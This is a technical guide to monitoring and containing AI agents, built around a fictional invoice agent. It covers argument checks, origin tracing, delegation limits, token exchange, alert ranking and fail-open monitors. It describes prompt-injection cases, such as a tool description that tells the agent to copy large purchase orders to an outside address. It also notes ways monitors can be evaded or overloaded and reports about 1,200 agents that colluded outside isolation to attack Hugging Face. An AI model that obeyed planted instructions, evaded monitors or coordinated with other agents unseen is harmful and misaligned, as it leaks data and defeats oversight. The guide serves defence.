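| Database query | Structure, with the constants removed | A familiar query for the wrong person's record |
| Code | Files and network addresses it uses when run | Harm to files it normally uses |

A first-seen check works well for an agent that writes to the same suppliers every month, but it would constantly raise alerts for one that answers enquiries from the public. If suppliers use a shared mail provider such as Gmail, the company should compare full addresses. It can also compare each new domain with known ones to find near-copies, such as `northpakc.example`.

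Order numbers are new in most tasks, so a first-seen check would flag nearly all of them. Checking whether the order belongs to the supplier is more useful. Liu and colleagues' detector uses a language model to make similar comparisons between the steps of a task.

Simple baselines work poorly for free text and code because almost every value is new, and a tiny edit can change its effect. `DELETE FROM drafts WHERE id = 7` removes one draft, while `DELETE FROM drafts WHERE id > 7` may remove thousands. These two queries would still differ with their constants removed, but code can achieve the same result in countless ways. *AttriGuard* (2026), which reruns an agent's step with less influence from outside text, found that requiring identical calls was too strict because a harmless rerun may word a summary differently. It uses a language model to judge calls that have the same tool but different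 arguments.

Ready-made detectors for hidden instructions can also cause many false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested such detectors on harmless tool results, which an agent may later copy into its arguments. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 1.2 per cent of ordinary emails, but 30 per cent of the tool results in one agent benchmark and 67 per cent in another. Another detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged less than 1 per cent in both benchmarks. A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary text is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on agent data.

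A company that runs its own model can also check the model's internal states for signs of an incorrect tool call. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to do this on 18 models. The classifiers could detect some arguments with the correct type but the wrong value, which ordinary logging might not record as errors. Companies that use a commercial model through an API normally can't use this method because they don't have access to the internal states.

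### Tracing where a value came from

A familiar value can still be wrong for the task. In a test case from *Agent-Sentry*, a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, but hidden instructions make it email a colleague called Lily. Other users have legitimate reasons to email her, so a list of permitted recipients would either let the attack through or block their messages. But here the user never mentioned Lily, and her address came from a tool result. On the same benchmark, Progent, which uses written rules and permitted values, blocked 97.7 per cent of attacks but allowed only 69.2 per cent of harmless runs.

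The simplest way to trace a value is to search for it in the user's request and earlier tool results. Suppose the invoice agent is about to send a message acknowledging an invoice. If the recipient's address appears in the accounting system's supplier record, the company already knows it. If the address appears only in the invoice, whoever sent the invoice chose it, and the gateway should hold the message for review.

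The rule has to depend on what the argument does. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a web page may supply the body of an email that summarises it, but should not determine the recipient. The paper's monitor, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and sets the trust required for that role. When a value combines several sources, it gets the trust level of the least trusted one. A trusted procedure can clear a value for a particular role. For example, the amount in a payment draft has to come from the supplier's invoice, so the company could require software to match it with the purchase order before accepting it.

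In diagnostic tests, PACT stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate task when it was given perfect information about origins. When it had to infer the origins in AgentDojo, it still stopped every attack with the three strongest models, but the agents completed only 38 to 46 per cent of their tasks. On 20 real MCP tools, it inferred the origin correctly 77.4 per cent of the time.

It is difficult to infer where an argument's value came from because a model may rewrite or summarise what it reads, and a search for the original text then finds nothing. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) adds that untrusted text can influence a decision without supplying any of the values in the call. If an agent runs a certain tool whenever an email contains the word "urgent", the tool's arguments may contain nothing from the email.

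*Agent-Sentry* checks arguments using both their origins and lists of known values. The agent's model reports the source of each argument, and the system checks whether the value appears there. A classifier first judges the pattern of calls and sources. If the result is unclear, the system checks whether recipients, accounts, file references and similar values appeared in earlier harmless runs. It doesn't keep lists of amounts, message bodies or web addresses, because these change too often. A language model judges the remaining cases, about 3 per cent of actions.

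| Test of *Agent-Sentry* | Attacked runs blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Its own benchmark | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| Original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, not used in training | 90.9% | 35.6% |

In many of the original tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the account number and amount come from an untrusted document. The researchers consider such requests unrealistic and wrote their own benchmark with more details in the user's request. But the invoice agent's work is much like the original tasks, so the higher false-alarm rate may be a better guide to its performance. Both tests also reuse the same set of attack goals, so they don't show how well the system would handle new ones.

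Knowing where a value came from doesn't prove that anyone authorised the action. *AgentSentry* (2026), which describes a different system from *Agent-Sentry*, notes that harmless and malicious content can arrive through the same permitted tool. *Agent-Sentry* may also miss a fake invoice that looks real but contains the attacker's account number. For the invoice agent, comparing the account number with the one in the supplier's record is more reliable than judging the text.

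These systems generally trust the user's request. The NSA is more cautious and recommends blocking or restricting the forwarding of parameters that may come from a user or whose source is unclear. A company whose agent talks to the public should follow the NSA's advice, since the user may be the attacker.

### What a detector can do with redacted values

Redaction can remove the values these checks need. The metadata detector that Zavrak tested had only a hash in place of the arguments, and its ranking accuracy was 64 per cent. The same type of detector reached 92 per cent when it had the arguments and responses.

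That hash was particularly crude because it reduced all of a call's arguments to a single number out of 10,000. A change in any field could change the number, and similar numbers didn't mean similar arguments. A separate keyed hash for each field preserves more information, though Zavrak didn't test this.

| What the log keeps | Check that still works | Check that no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed hash of a recipient's domain | First use of the domain | Similarity to a known domain |
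| Keyed hash of a bank account | Match with the supplier's record | Whether the number is valid |
| Length of a message | An unusually long message | What the message says |
| Size category, such as 10,000 to 99,999 rows | A large jump from the usual category | Differences within the category |
| Type of data found, such as "bank account" | Bank details in a web search | Whose details they are |

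The company has to standardise values before hashing them. Otherwise, the same bank account number written with and without spaces would produce two different hashes. Hashing the full email address and the domain separately lets the company check both.

Running the checks before redaction is better still. The gateway can score the row limit, compare the recipient with the supplier's record and trace the value's origin while it has the full call in memory. It then writes the results to the log and removes the sensitive values. For the large export, the log might keep the table's name, the score of 10.1 and the version of the rule. This protects the data without weakening the original check, but the company can't apply a new rule to old calls unless it still has their full content in the restricted store.

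## Detecting spikes in delegation between agents

When the invoice agent hands a supplier check to another agent, the resulting tool calls appear in the other agent's records. If it hands out forty checks for one invoice, the searches and costs are spread across forty runs, each of which may look normal. The company therefore needs a record of the hand-offs. It can't assume it has one, because the Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that agents may create sub-agents, or follow long chains of delegation, in ways operators can't always see.

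### Recording a delegation as a link in a tree

A delegation links a parent agent to a child agent. The links that come from one task form a tree, and the agent that received the original task is its root. This fictional record describes one supplier check:

```json
{
  "delegation_id": "dg-7714",
  "root_id": "dg-7702",
  "parent": "invoice-agent/run-3182",
  "child": "supplier-check/run-0951",
  "depth": 1,
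  "task": { "type": "check_supplier", "supplier_id": "S-31940" },
  "authority": ["orders:read, order PO-6618 only"],
  "started": "2026-09-14T09:31:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-09-14T09:41:00Z"
}
```

The run numbers matter because several copies of the same agent may be working at once. The authority field lists only the permissions the parent passed on, and the child may also have its own.

Software has to write this record when the delegation happens, because an investigator can't reliably reconstruct it from traces. Suppose one run of the supplier-check agent works for the invoice agent and a purchasing agent at the same time, and the log shows four web searches under one trace. Any of the four could belong to either parent. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove the general point that logs and traces alone can't show which delegation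 an action belonged to. (The six-event example they give doesn't illustrate it, because the two assignments it compares turn out to be identical, but the proof doesn't depend on the example.)

Session identifiers can't reliably track delegations. According to Mishra and Sharad, retries can create several sessions for one delegation, agents on different systems produce separate sessions, and a flat identifier can't show that one delegation led to another. They propose a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to each tool call as it happens and records which delegation led to each new one.

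In the invoice agent's call records, `parent_agent` is null, which can mean either that no other agent delegated the work or that the record is incomplete. The company should write an explicit value such as `root` for agents that a person or an email started, and treat null as a missing record.

### Five measures of delegation

| Measure | Calculation | Possible reason for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Links between the root and the furthest agent | Agents keep passing the task on |
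| Breadth | The most children that any one agent created | An agent split its work into many pieces |
| Rate | New delegations per minute or hour | More work, or a fault that creates agents |
| Repeated loops | Times the same parent, child and task recur in one tree | Retries, or agents handing work back and forth |
| Share with no recorded parent | Child agents missing from the delegation log ÷ all child agents | Lost records, or agents that started outside the normal route |

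As it does for tool calls, the company can use past counts to set thresholds for delegation depth, breadth, rate and loops, both per invoice and per hour.

Measuring the share of child agents with no recorded parent requires a second source, because the delegation log doesn't include delegations that went unrecorded. Suppose the authorization server issued tokens to 64 child agents in a day and the delegation log contains 61 of them. The share is 3 ÷ 64, or 4.7 per cent, and someone should find out how the three missing agents started. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents, comparing it periodically with the agents running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it.

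### How quickly a tree can grow

If every agent creates *b* children and this continues for *d* levels below the first agent, the total number of agents is

*N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

| Level | Three children each | Four children each |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 27 | 64 |
| 4 | 81 | 256 |
| Total | 121 | 341 |

If each agent delegates to three others, four levels of delegation produce 121 agents, including the first. A fourth child per agent almost triples the total, to 341. Most of these agents are in the last level, so an alert that arrives when the third level is complete would come after only 40 of the 121 agents, or 85 of the 341, had started. A fifth level would bring the totals to 364 and 1,365.

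Suppose the company allows at most four children per agent, four levels and 50 agents in a tree. Each limit stops a case that the other two would allow:

| Case | Breadth | Depth | Agents | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of 30 hand-offs | 1 | 30 | 31 | Depth |
| One agent creates 40 searchers | 40 | 1 | 41 | Breadth |
| Three children each for four levels | 3 | 4 | 121 | Total |

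Without the limit on the total, the other two limits would permit a tree of 341 agents. The breadth limit should count every child an agent has created, including those that have finished. Otherwise an agent could keep creating children one at a time, each after the last had failed, without ever reaching the limit.

The total number of agents in a tree is also the hardest limit to enforce. An agent's own software can count its children, and the delegation record contains the depth, but nothing inside a single agent shows the size of the whole tree. The software that starts agents therefore needs a shared counter for each root, and should add to it before starting a child. If it added afterwards, ten agents could all read a total of 49 at once and each create one more.

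### Keeping the user and each agent in the record

The delegation log records who handed work to whom, but the accounting system has only the token that arrives with a request. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how a program can trade one token for another that names both the user and the agent acting for that user.

To read the purchase order, the supplier-check agent sends the authorization server the invoice agent's token as the `subject_token` and a token that proves its own identity as the `actor_token`. It asks for the scope `orders:read`. The server checks both tokens. If the subject token contains a `may_act` claim, which names a party allowed to act for the user, the server can check that too. It then issues a short-lived token with contents like these:

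```json
{
  "aud": "https://accounting.example",
  "sub": "staff-0417",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1789378860,
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-check",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The `sub` claim at the top identifies the employee the agents work for. The outer `act` claim (for "actor") names the agent now using the token, and the nested one names the agent before it. A longer chain would have more nested `act` claims, with the earliest agent in the innermost one.

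If the request has no `actor_token`, the result is impersonation. The new token names only the employee, so the accounting system can't distinguish the agent from that person. The company should therefore log every exchange and look for requests without an actor token.

The actor claim has several limits:

- The accounting system must not use earlier agents in the chain when it decides whether to allow a request. They are there for information, so a rule such as "only when the invoice agent asked" needs another mechanism.
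- Exchanging a token doesn't invalidate the old one. If the child received the parent's token in order to exchange it, it may still be able to use that token. One remedy, which matches an example in the standard, is to give the child a token that only the authorization server accepts.
- The old and new tokens aren't closely linked. Revoking the invoice agent's token doesn't necessarily revoke the ones that came from it, so the company needs short lifetimes and a log of which token led to which.
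- The standard doesn't specify whether a server should merge repeated entries. An agent that exchanges its token twice may appear twice, which would make the chain look deeper than it is.

Servers also have no common rule for carrying the chain through several exchanges. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 doesn't define how servers should extend, preserve or validate the chain. They propose an identifier that stays the same throughout the workflow and, for stronger evidence, a signed proof from each agent that passes work on. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that existing specifications don't represent actors consistently across token types. Both documents are drafts, so a company should test how its own authorization server handles the claim.

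Even a complete chain describes only one path from the root to the current agent, so its length gives the depth but not how many other children each agent created. Prasad and colleagues deliberately exclude discovering sibling agents from their proposal, so breadth and totals have to come from the delegation log.

### What a shared service account hides

Many organisations run their automated software under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If the invoice agent, the supplier-check agent and a reporting agent all use the account `finance-agents`, a burst of 400 look-ups in the accounting system's log could come from one faulty agent or from forty agents making ten each. Token exchange doesn't help if every agent authenticates with this account, because each layer of the actor claim would contain the same name.

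With a shared account, the company also can't limit each agent to the permissions it needs. The invoice agent has to create payment drafts, so the supplier-check agent can create them too. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance adds that keys shared by several agents are easier to steal, and recommends giving each agent its own identity with its own keys or certificates. The company can apply this by giving each agent type an identity and logging the run number, which avoids creating a permanent account for each short-lived child agent.

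### Testing a child's authority against its parent's

A parent agent shouldn't be able to delegate authority it doesn't have. The company can check this with the same set subtraction it already uses for connectors, replacing the approved list with the parent's authority. If *C* is the set of actions the child can take and *P* is the set the parent can take, *C* \ *P* should be empty.

| Permission | Invoice agent | Supplier-check agent | Within the parent's authority? |
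|---|---|---|---|
| Read purchase orders | All orders | Order PO-6618 | Yes |
| Create payment drafts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search the company register | No | Yes | No |
| Search the web | No | Yes | No |
| Expiry | 17:00 | 09:41 | Yes |

The supplier-check agent fails the test because of its two searches, which are why the invoice agent delegates to it. Giving the invoice agent web access would make the test pass, but an agent that reads confidential mail could then send that mail directly to the internet. It is better to approve the child's own permissions separately. If *S* is that approved set, the company raises an alert when *C* contains anything that is in neither *P* nor *S* (*C* \ (*P* ∪ *S*) is non-empty). The authority that the parent passes on must still come entirely from *P*.

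If every link passes this stricter check on what the parent hands over, no agent can receive delegated authority that the root lacked. If any link has no record, this guarantee doesn't hold for the agents below it.

The comparison has to use the parent's current authority. If an administrator removes the invoice agent's access to orders at 09:35, a child with a token issued at 09:31 can still read orders until the token expires at 09:41, unless someone revokes it first. Spending limits also need a check across all the children. If the invoice agent may draft payments of up to €10,000 a day and gives two children the same limit, each child passes the check on its own, but together they can draft €20,000 a day.

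The company can also test the authorization server directly with a script that acts as the invoice agent's child and requests `payments:release`, a scope the invoice agent doesn't have. The server should refuse, but RFC 8693 leaves such policies to each deployment, so a server can follow the standard and still grant the request.

### SentinelAgent's graph of agents and tools

Checking hand-offs one at a time can miss a harmful sequence in which each one is permitted. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) describes a monitor that treats the whole system as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as edges.

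The monitor first builds a graph of every interaction the system's design allows. A language model suggests which paths through the graph are normal and which could be attacks, and security staff correct the list. While the agents run, the monitor builds a second graph from their traces. It uses one model to check each agent's behaviour and LlamaFirewall, the software that includes AlignmentCheck, to check the messages between agents. It also compares the path so far with the listed attack paths. If the path matches one, the monitor repeats its checks with a stricter threshold, and if it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to staff. He and colleagues considered treating every unexpected path as an attack, but concluded this would cause too many false alarms.

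The researchers tested the monitor on two systems. One was an email assistant with three agents that sorted, summarised and answered messages. The researchers wrote emails that made the assistant forward a malicious link and reveal the user's calendar, and the monitor detected both attacks. These attacks used paths that also occur in normal work, so the monitor had to examine the content of the messages and calls. The other system was Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose set of agents, in which an orchestrator assigns work to specialists. A text file contained the claim that it could be read only by running it as a program. The orchestrator passed the file to the agent that executes code, and that agent uploaded a private settings file to an outside server. The monitor traced the attack back through these hand-offs.

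These case studies show that a graph can help explain an attack that crosses several agents. They don't establish how often the monitor would detect one, because He and colleagues made the attack traces themselves and report no detection or false-alarm rate. Each system had at most a handful of agents, and neither test involved a sudden increase in delegation. He and colleagues also acknowledge that maintaining the graph could take substantial resources in a large system, where a spike would be most likely to overload it. A company could still calculate the depth and breadth of delegation from such a graph without a language model.

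### Growth that stays below the limits

A more recent paper, *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026), reports measured results for slow changes. It compares an agent's behaviour with a record made when the company approved the agent, using a score that combines the mix of tools, their average risk and the average depth of delegation. Fixed rules ran alongside the score, including a maximum delegation depth of 10.

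The fixed rules did not trigger in any of the tests, while the score detected each type of drift between 9 and 258 steps after it began. In one run of 300 steps, the share of low-risk look-ups fell from 72 per cent in the first 50 steps to 26 per cent in the last 50. But every delegation in that run had a depth of 1, so it does not show whether the score can detect deeper trees. Most of the tests were simulations, and in a test with LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, a fixed procedure chose the tools. The detection delays could be quite different for agents whose choices vary.

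Fernandez also proves that a pass-or-fail signal can't show whether an agent still behaves as it did at approval, because two sequences that both pass produce the same signal. If the average delegation depth rises from 1 to 3 over several months under a limit of 4, the company will notice only if it recorded the depth of the trees that passed.

### Agents that communicate without delegating

All these measures depend on recorded delegations, and agents can coordinate without them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. A log of approved delegations between isolated agents should be empty,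 so depth and breadth calculated from it could have stayed at zero throughout.

The company should therefore also count messages between agents, files that one agent writes and another reads, and network connections between the machines they run on. Counting how many different agents each one communicates with is useful because a few busy pairs can produce as many messages as a large connected group. If two agents have no reason to communicate, the expected count is zero, and the company can investigate any contact without first building a baseline.

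Some of this traffic never appears in the agent framework's own log. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes software that runs an agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of every process there. It would record a child agent that started as a new process on the same machine, even if the framework logged nothing. If the child ran on another company's server, the software would record only the connection. In tests, the monitoring didn't significantly affect the agents' running time. In 92.2 per cent of comparisons, summaries of repeated runs of one task were more alike than sets that included another task. These comparisons tested whether the summaries could distinguish tasks, so they don't show how reliably the software would reveal unrecorded delegation.

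### Planned work, retries and harmful spikes

Some systems create many agents by design. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) describes one that analyses firmware, the built-in software of electronic devices, in which any agent can divide its task and create sub-agents. Repeated runs produced very similar numbers of agents. If a company's agents are as consistent, it can learn how many agents each type of task normally involves, and a large number needn't cause an alert if it is normal for that task.

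For occasional large jobs, someone can declare the plan in advance. Suppose the finance department wants to check 200 suppliers at the end of the quarter. The plan allows 200 child agents at a depth of 1, each with a different supplier number and access only to the company register and the web, until 18:00. This raises the limits for that tree only. If a child creates a child of its own, the work has departed from the plan, even though the total is still close to 200. As with change tickets, no agent should be able to approve its own plan.

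When a spike has no plan, the tasks usually reveal more than the count. Suppose one invoice leads to forty hand-offs, where one is usual:

| Evidence in the delegation records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Forty supplier numbers, all from subcontractors on the purchase order, and forty results | Legitimate parallel work |
| One supplier number forty times, with a time-out after each attempt | A retry loop |
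| Two agents alternate, the depth keeps rising and no result comes back | A fault in how the agents divide the work |
| Forty unrelated firms named only in the invoice text | Possibly hidden instructions |
| Children with no recorded parent, or with authority that the task doesn't need | Possibly an attack or a serious misconfiguration |

Dividing the number of distinct tasks by the number of delegations helps find loops. The ratio is 1 for the subcontractors and 0.025 (1 ÷ 40) for the retries. The calculation should identify tasks by fields such as the supplier number, because a model may word the same request differently each time. Each retry should also keep the original delegation identifier and add an attempt number, so that the log shows one delegation that failed repeatedly rather than forty separate ones.

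Retries can multiply just as child agents do. If agents at four successive levels each try a failing hand-off three times, the agent below them may receive the task 81 times (3⁴), even though no agent made more than three attempts per request it received. A shared limit on attempts across the whole tree prevents this.

An attacker can also imitate legitimate work by sending an invoice that lists forty plausible subcontractors, each of which needs a separate check. The delegation tree would be wide and shallow, with no repeated tasks. Comparing the names with the purchase order would expose the false ones, unless the attacker had also altered the order. Some harmful delegations cause no spike. If the invoice agent passes its permission to create payment drafts to a single child agent that only needs to search the web, every count stays normal, so the company has to check the permissions passed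 in each delegation, whatever the size of the tree.

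## Ranking alerts and responding to them

An attack may leave small signs in several records even when every count is normal. One analyst might notice a changed description and another a new permission, and neither might see their finding as urgent. The company therefore has to combine related signals before deciding which alerts come first and how to respond to them.

### One incident in four records

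On Monday 21 September the mail connector gained permission to send. The change ticket covered only the invoices mailbox, but the mail system could not limit the permission to that mailbox, so the security team temporarily accepted the wider permission and closed the alert. Two days later the mail server changed the description of `read_message`, adding a sentence that told the agent to send a copy of any purchase order above €50,000 to an "audit archive" at an outside address.

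| Time | Event | Trace | Agent | Connector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:15 | The token gains `mail:send` | None | All that use the token | `mail-production` |
| Wednesday, 09:40 | The description of `read_message` changes | None | All that use the connector | `mail-production` |
| Wednesday, 11:06 | The agent calls `send_message` with a new recipient | `5b0e...` | `invoice-agent` | `mail-production` |
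| Wednesday, all day | The number of calls stays normal | Many | `invoice-agent` | All |

Linking these events takes more than one identifier. The trace connects the email to earlier calls in the same task, which show that the attached purchase order came from the accounting system. One of those calls was to `read_message`, and its record contains the new definition hash. The connector links the email to the permission that arrived on Monday. The agent's identifier helps when an attack spans several tasks, such as when the agent collects orders in one trace and sends them in another.

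Joining alerts by connector alone would link too many of them. If 50 agents use the same mail server, the company would link one changed description to every alert that any of them raises. It can require a closer link, such as a call that used the new scope or a session that had the new description in its context. It should also keep closed alerts available for joining for some weeks, because an attacker can wait before acting. In this incident, the permission alert had been closed for two days when it became relevant.

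AWS recommends sorting alerts into separate queues, with automated investigation for performance problems, human review for unusual behaviour, and immediate escalation for security problems. It warns that teams start to ignore real problems when every alert is equally urgent. But related signals should be combined before they reach the queues, or parts of one incident may go to different people. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends a "control tower", a central layer that collects data on all of an organisation's agents and can recommend or automate responses.

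### Why anomaly scores don't simply add up

Multiplying the probabilities of several signals, or equivalently adding scores based on their logarithms, can make alerts seem much rarer than they are if the signals aren't independent. Suppose three checks each flag 1 per cent of harmless sessions. If they were independent, all three would flag the same harmless session once in a million, or 0.1 times in 100,000 sessions. But if a new release of the agent makes 0.5 per cent of sessions fail all three checks, the company would get about 500 such alerts in 100,000 sessions, each scored as a one-in-a-million event.

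*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, an online summary of a March 2026 talk by Salesforce's security staff, describes comparing activity with separate baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation. It calls an anomaly in all three "statistically near-impossible by chance", but that would be true only if the three were independent. A large year-end export may be unusual against all three baselines because they all count the same rows.

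The invoice agent's new permission and its new recipient are also closely related, because the agent had never sent mail before Monday and so every address it writes to that week is new. The supplier record is better evidence, since acknowledgements go to addresses in that record and the "audit archive" isn't in it.

When several signals could share a cause, the company can use only the highest of their scores. If it has enough history, it can instead count how often the same combination of signals occurred in harmless sessions.

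The normal call rate is also weak evidence against an attack. Suppose the rate is normal on 95 per cent of harmless days and on 90 per cent of days with a one-message attack. A normal rate then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, so it shouldn't lower the alert's priority.

### A simple ranking rule

The company can rank alerts by multiplying two scores, one for certainty and one for harm:

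| Score | Certainty that something is wrong | Harm if the action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour is unusual for this agent | Easy to undo, such as a search |
| 2 | Something differs from the approved state and nobody has explained it | Takes work to undo, such as a batch of wrong payment drafts |
| 3 | The agent broke a fixed rule, or two independent records disagree | Impossible to undo, such as data sent outside the company |

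An alert that scores 9 goes to someone immediately, one that scores 6 gets a review the same day, and the rest wait. The scores only rank alerts, so a 6 isn't twice as urgent as a 3.

As in the WhatsApp demonstration, one tool's description can affect calls to another, so the harm score should reflect everything the agent could do. The invoice agent can now send mail, so the altered description of `read_message` scores 2 × 3 = 6. That alert is still awaiting review at 11:06. The new recipient scores 1 × 3 = 3 on its own. The gateway's check of the supplier record then shows that the call breaks the rule that purchase orders may go only to the supplier named in them, so the joined alert scores 9.

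The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends classifying agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes an automatic check that replaces most of the coding agent's requests for approval, provides a finer scale for harm. The scale runs from 0 (a reversible action in the user's own workspace) through 7 (damage such as deleted rows in a live database) to 10 (irreversible harm to the whole company). A second scale rates how explicitly the user asked for the action, which helps distinguish harmful requests from cases where the agent went too far.

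Some combinations of access and exposure warrant a higher harm score before anything has happened. AWS singles out agents that have access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The invoice agent had the first two from the start and gained the third on Monday.

### Matching the response to the signal

| Response | Signal that justifies it | Can it be automatic? | Cost of a false alarm |
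|---|---|---|---|
| Record the event | One weak anomaly | Yes | Storage and some reading time |
| Ask for approval | A new recipient; the first use of a permission | Yes, but a person decides | Delay, and staff who get used to approving |
| Block one tool | An unreviewed change to its definition; repeated failures | Yes, if the work can wait | Tasks that need the tool queue up |
| Reduce scopes | A permission that no ticket covers | Yes, back to the last approved set | Work that relies on the new permission fails |
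| Revoke a token | Signs that someone has stolen it | Yes, if only one agent uses it | Everything that uses the token stops |
| Stop the agent | Harmful calls through several tools; repeated attempts to get round a block | Only for severe, fast-moving harm | All its work stops; for the invoice agent, 400 invoices a day |

People approve almost everything if they get enough requests. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. In a study it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one prompt that had been altered to show a clearly dangerous command. They rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89 per cent. The testers rejected about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers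 also weren't working on their own projects, and staff might take more care with their company's money. Still, the decline suggests requiring approval only for a few important calls. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, so people do object when they have something substantial to judge. For the held email, the approval request should show the new recipient, the attached order and the changed description together.

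The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends "trigger-action protocols", which automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The company chooses each trigger and its action in advance. For the invoice agent, the trigger could be an email to an address outside the supplier record while a mail tool has an unreviewed description. The action would be to remove `mail:send` and leave the reading permission, so the agent can keep drafting payments and only the acknowledgements are delayed. The guidance also says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval.

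Automatic restrictions work best when they are narrow and easy to reverse. Otherwise, an outsider who learns what triggers them could shut the agent down by sending strange invoices.

Faulty tools and suspected attacks also need different rules for recovery. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* suggests, as examples, cutting off a tool when half its calls fail within 60 seconds or five in a row time out, and trying it again after 30 seconds. That approach suits an outage, but after a suspected attack the tool should stay blocked until someone has reviewed the evidence, because a hostile server can respond normally when retried.

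### Containing an agent without losing the evidence

If the company stops the agent's process but leaves its credentials valid, a person or program can restart it with the same permissions. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* therefore sets a fixed order for containing an agent. First, software saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then revokes the agent's credentials. On AWS, it does this by attaching a deny-all policy to the agent's role, which preserves the role for investigators. Finally, it notifies dependent workflows so that they can switch to a fallback. AWS recommends requiring several people to authorise the agent's return.

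Saving the state first preserves evidence, but the agent may keep acting in the meantime. The gateway can block `send_message` before the snapshot begins.

The fallback for the invoice agent is probably finance staff entering invoices by hand. AWS advises keeping the systems and staff needed to maintain essential operations while agents are offline. A company without them will hesitate to stop an agent even when there is strong evidence that it should.

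### Blocking before a call or alerting after it

If the gateway holds the email at 11:06, the purchase order stays inside the company, whereas an alert at 11:07 can only prevent the next such email. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* reports that Salesforce's system processes data in batches and takes 12 to 24 hours to raise an alert. Salesforce's staff plan to score sessions as they happen and later to contain agents automatically. A day's delay may be acceptable for unusual searches, but it is far too long for payments or outgoing mail.

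Microsoft (2026) describes a check that runs before every tool call by an agent built in Copilot Studio, the company's software for making agents. The agent sends the call's parameters, the outputs of earlier steps and details of the user to Microsoft Defender, which allows or blocks the call. A block also creates an alert for the security team, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Defender has one second to respond. If every check took the full second, the invoice agent's six calls would take six seconds longer per invoice. An accounts department wouldn't notice that delay, but a customer waiting for an answer might.

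False alarms also do more harm when the check blocks the call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, an earlier version of the automatic check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real calls. At that rate, the invoice agent's 2,400 daily calls would produce about ten false blocks. Anthropic limits the damage by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands over to a person, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended. An unattended agent working in one long session would reach the limit of 20 through false blocks alone on about its third day, so the company should count refusals per task or per day.

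The check also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a benchmark by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich in which the check did much worse. The benchmark varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage the actions could do. Of 253 actions, the check missed 115 of the 142 that it should have blocked (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (20 per cent). The two tests used different tasks and labels, so neither test's rates will necessarily apply to another company's agent.

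A sensible approach is to check irreversible calls before they run and review the rest afterwards. For the invoice agent, the monitor would hold questionable emails but let searches and look-ups proceed. It would also hold questionable payment drafts, even though they can be undone until someone releases them, so that finance staff don't have to catch the errors themselves.

### When the monitor itself fails

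If a monitor doesn't respond, the gateway can either let the call through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). By default, Copilot Studio lets the agent continue if the outside monitor returns an error or takes more than a second, according to preview documentation from Microsoft. Administrators can choose to block instead. Another note in the documentation describes the one-second rule without mentioning this setting, so a company should test what happens after a time-out.

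The choice between failing open and failing closed can differ by tool. If the monitor is down for two hours during office hours, about 100 invoices arrive. The agent can read them and look up orders with little harm, while its emails and payment drafts wait in a queue. If every tool failed open, an attacker could overload the monitor and then act unobserved. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and that systems keep working in part when some functions fail.

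Simple fixed rules should run in the gateway, so that they still work when a separate detector is unavailable. The independent monitors that the guidance recommends also help during such an outage. If the gateway's detector was down from 11:00 to 13:00, staff can compare the mail service's delivery log for those hours with the supplier record. The two monitors shouldn't share a server or a credential, because one fault could then disable both.

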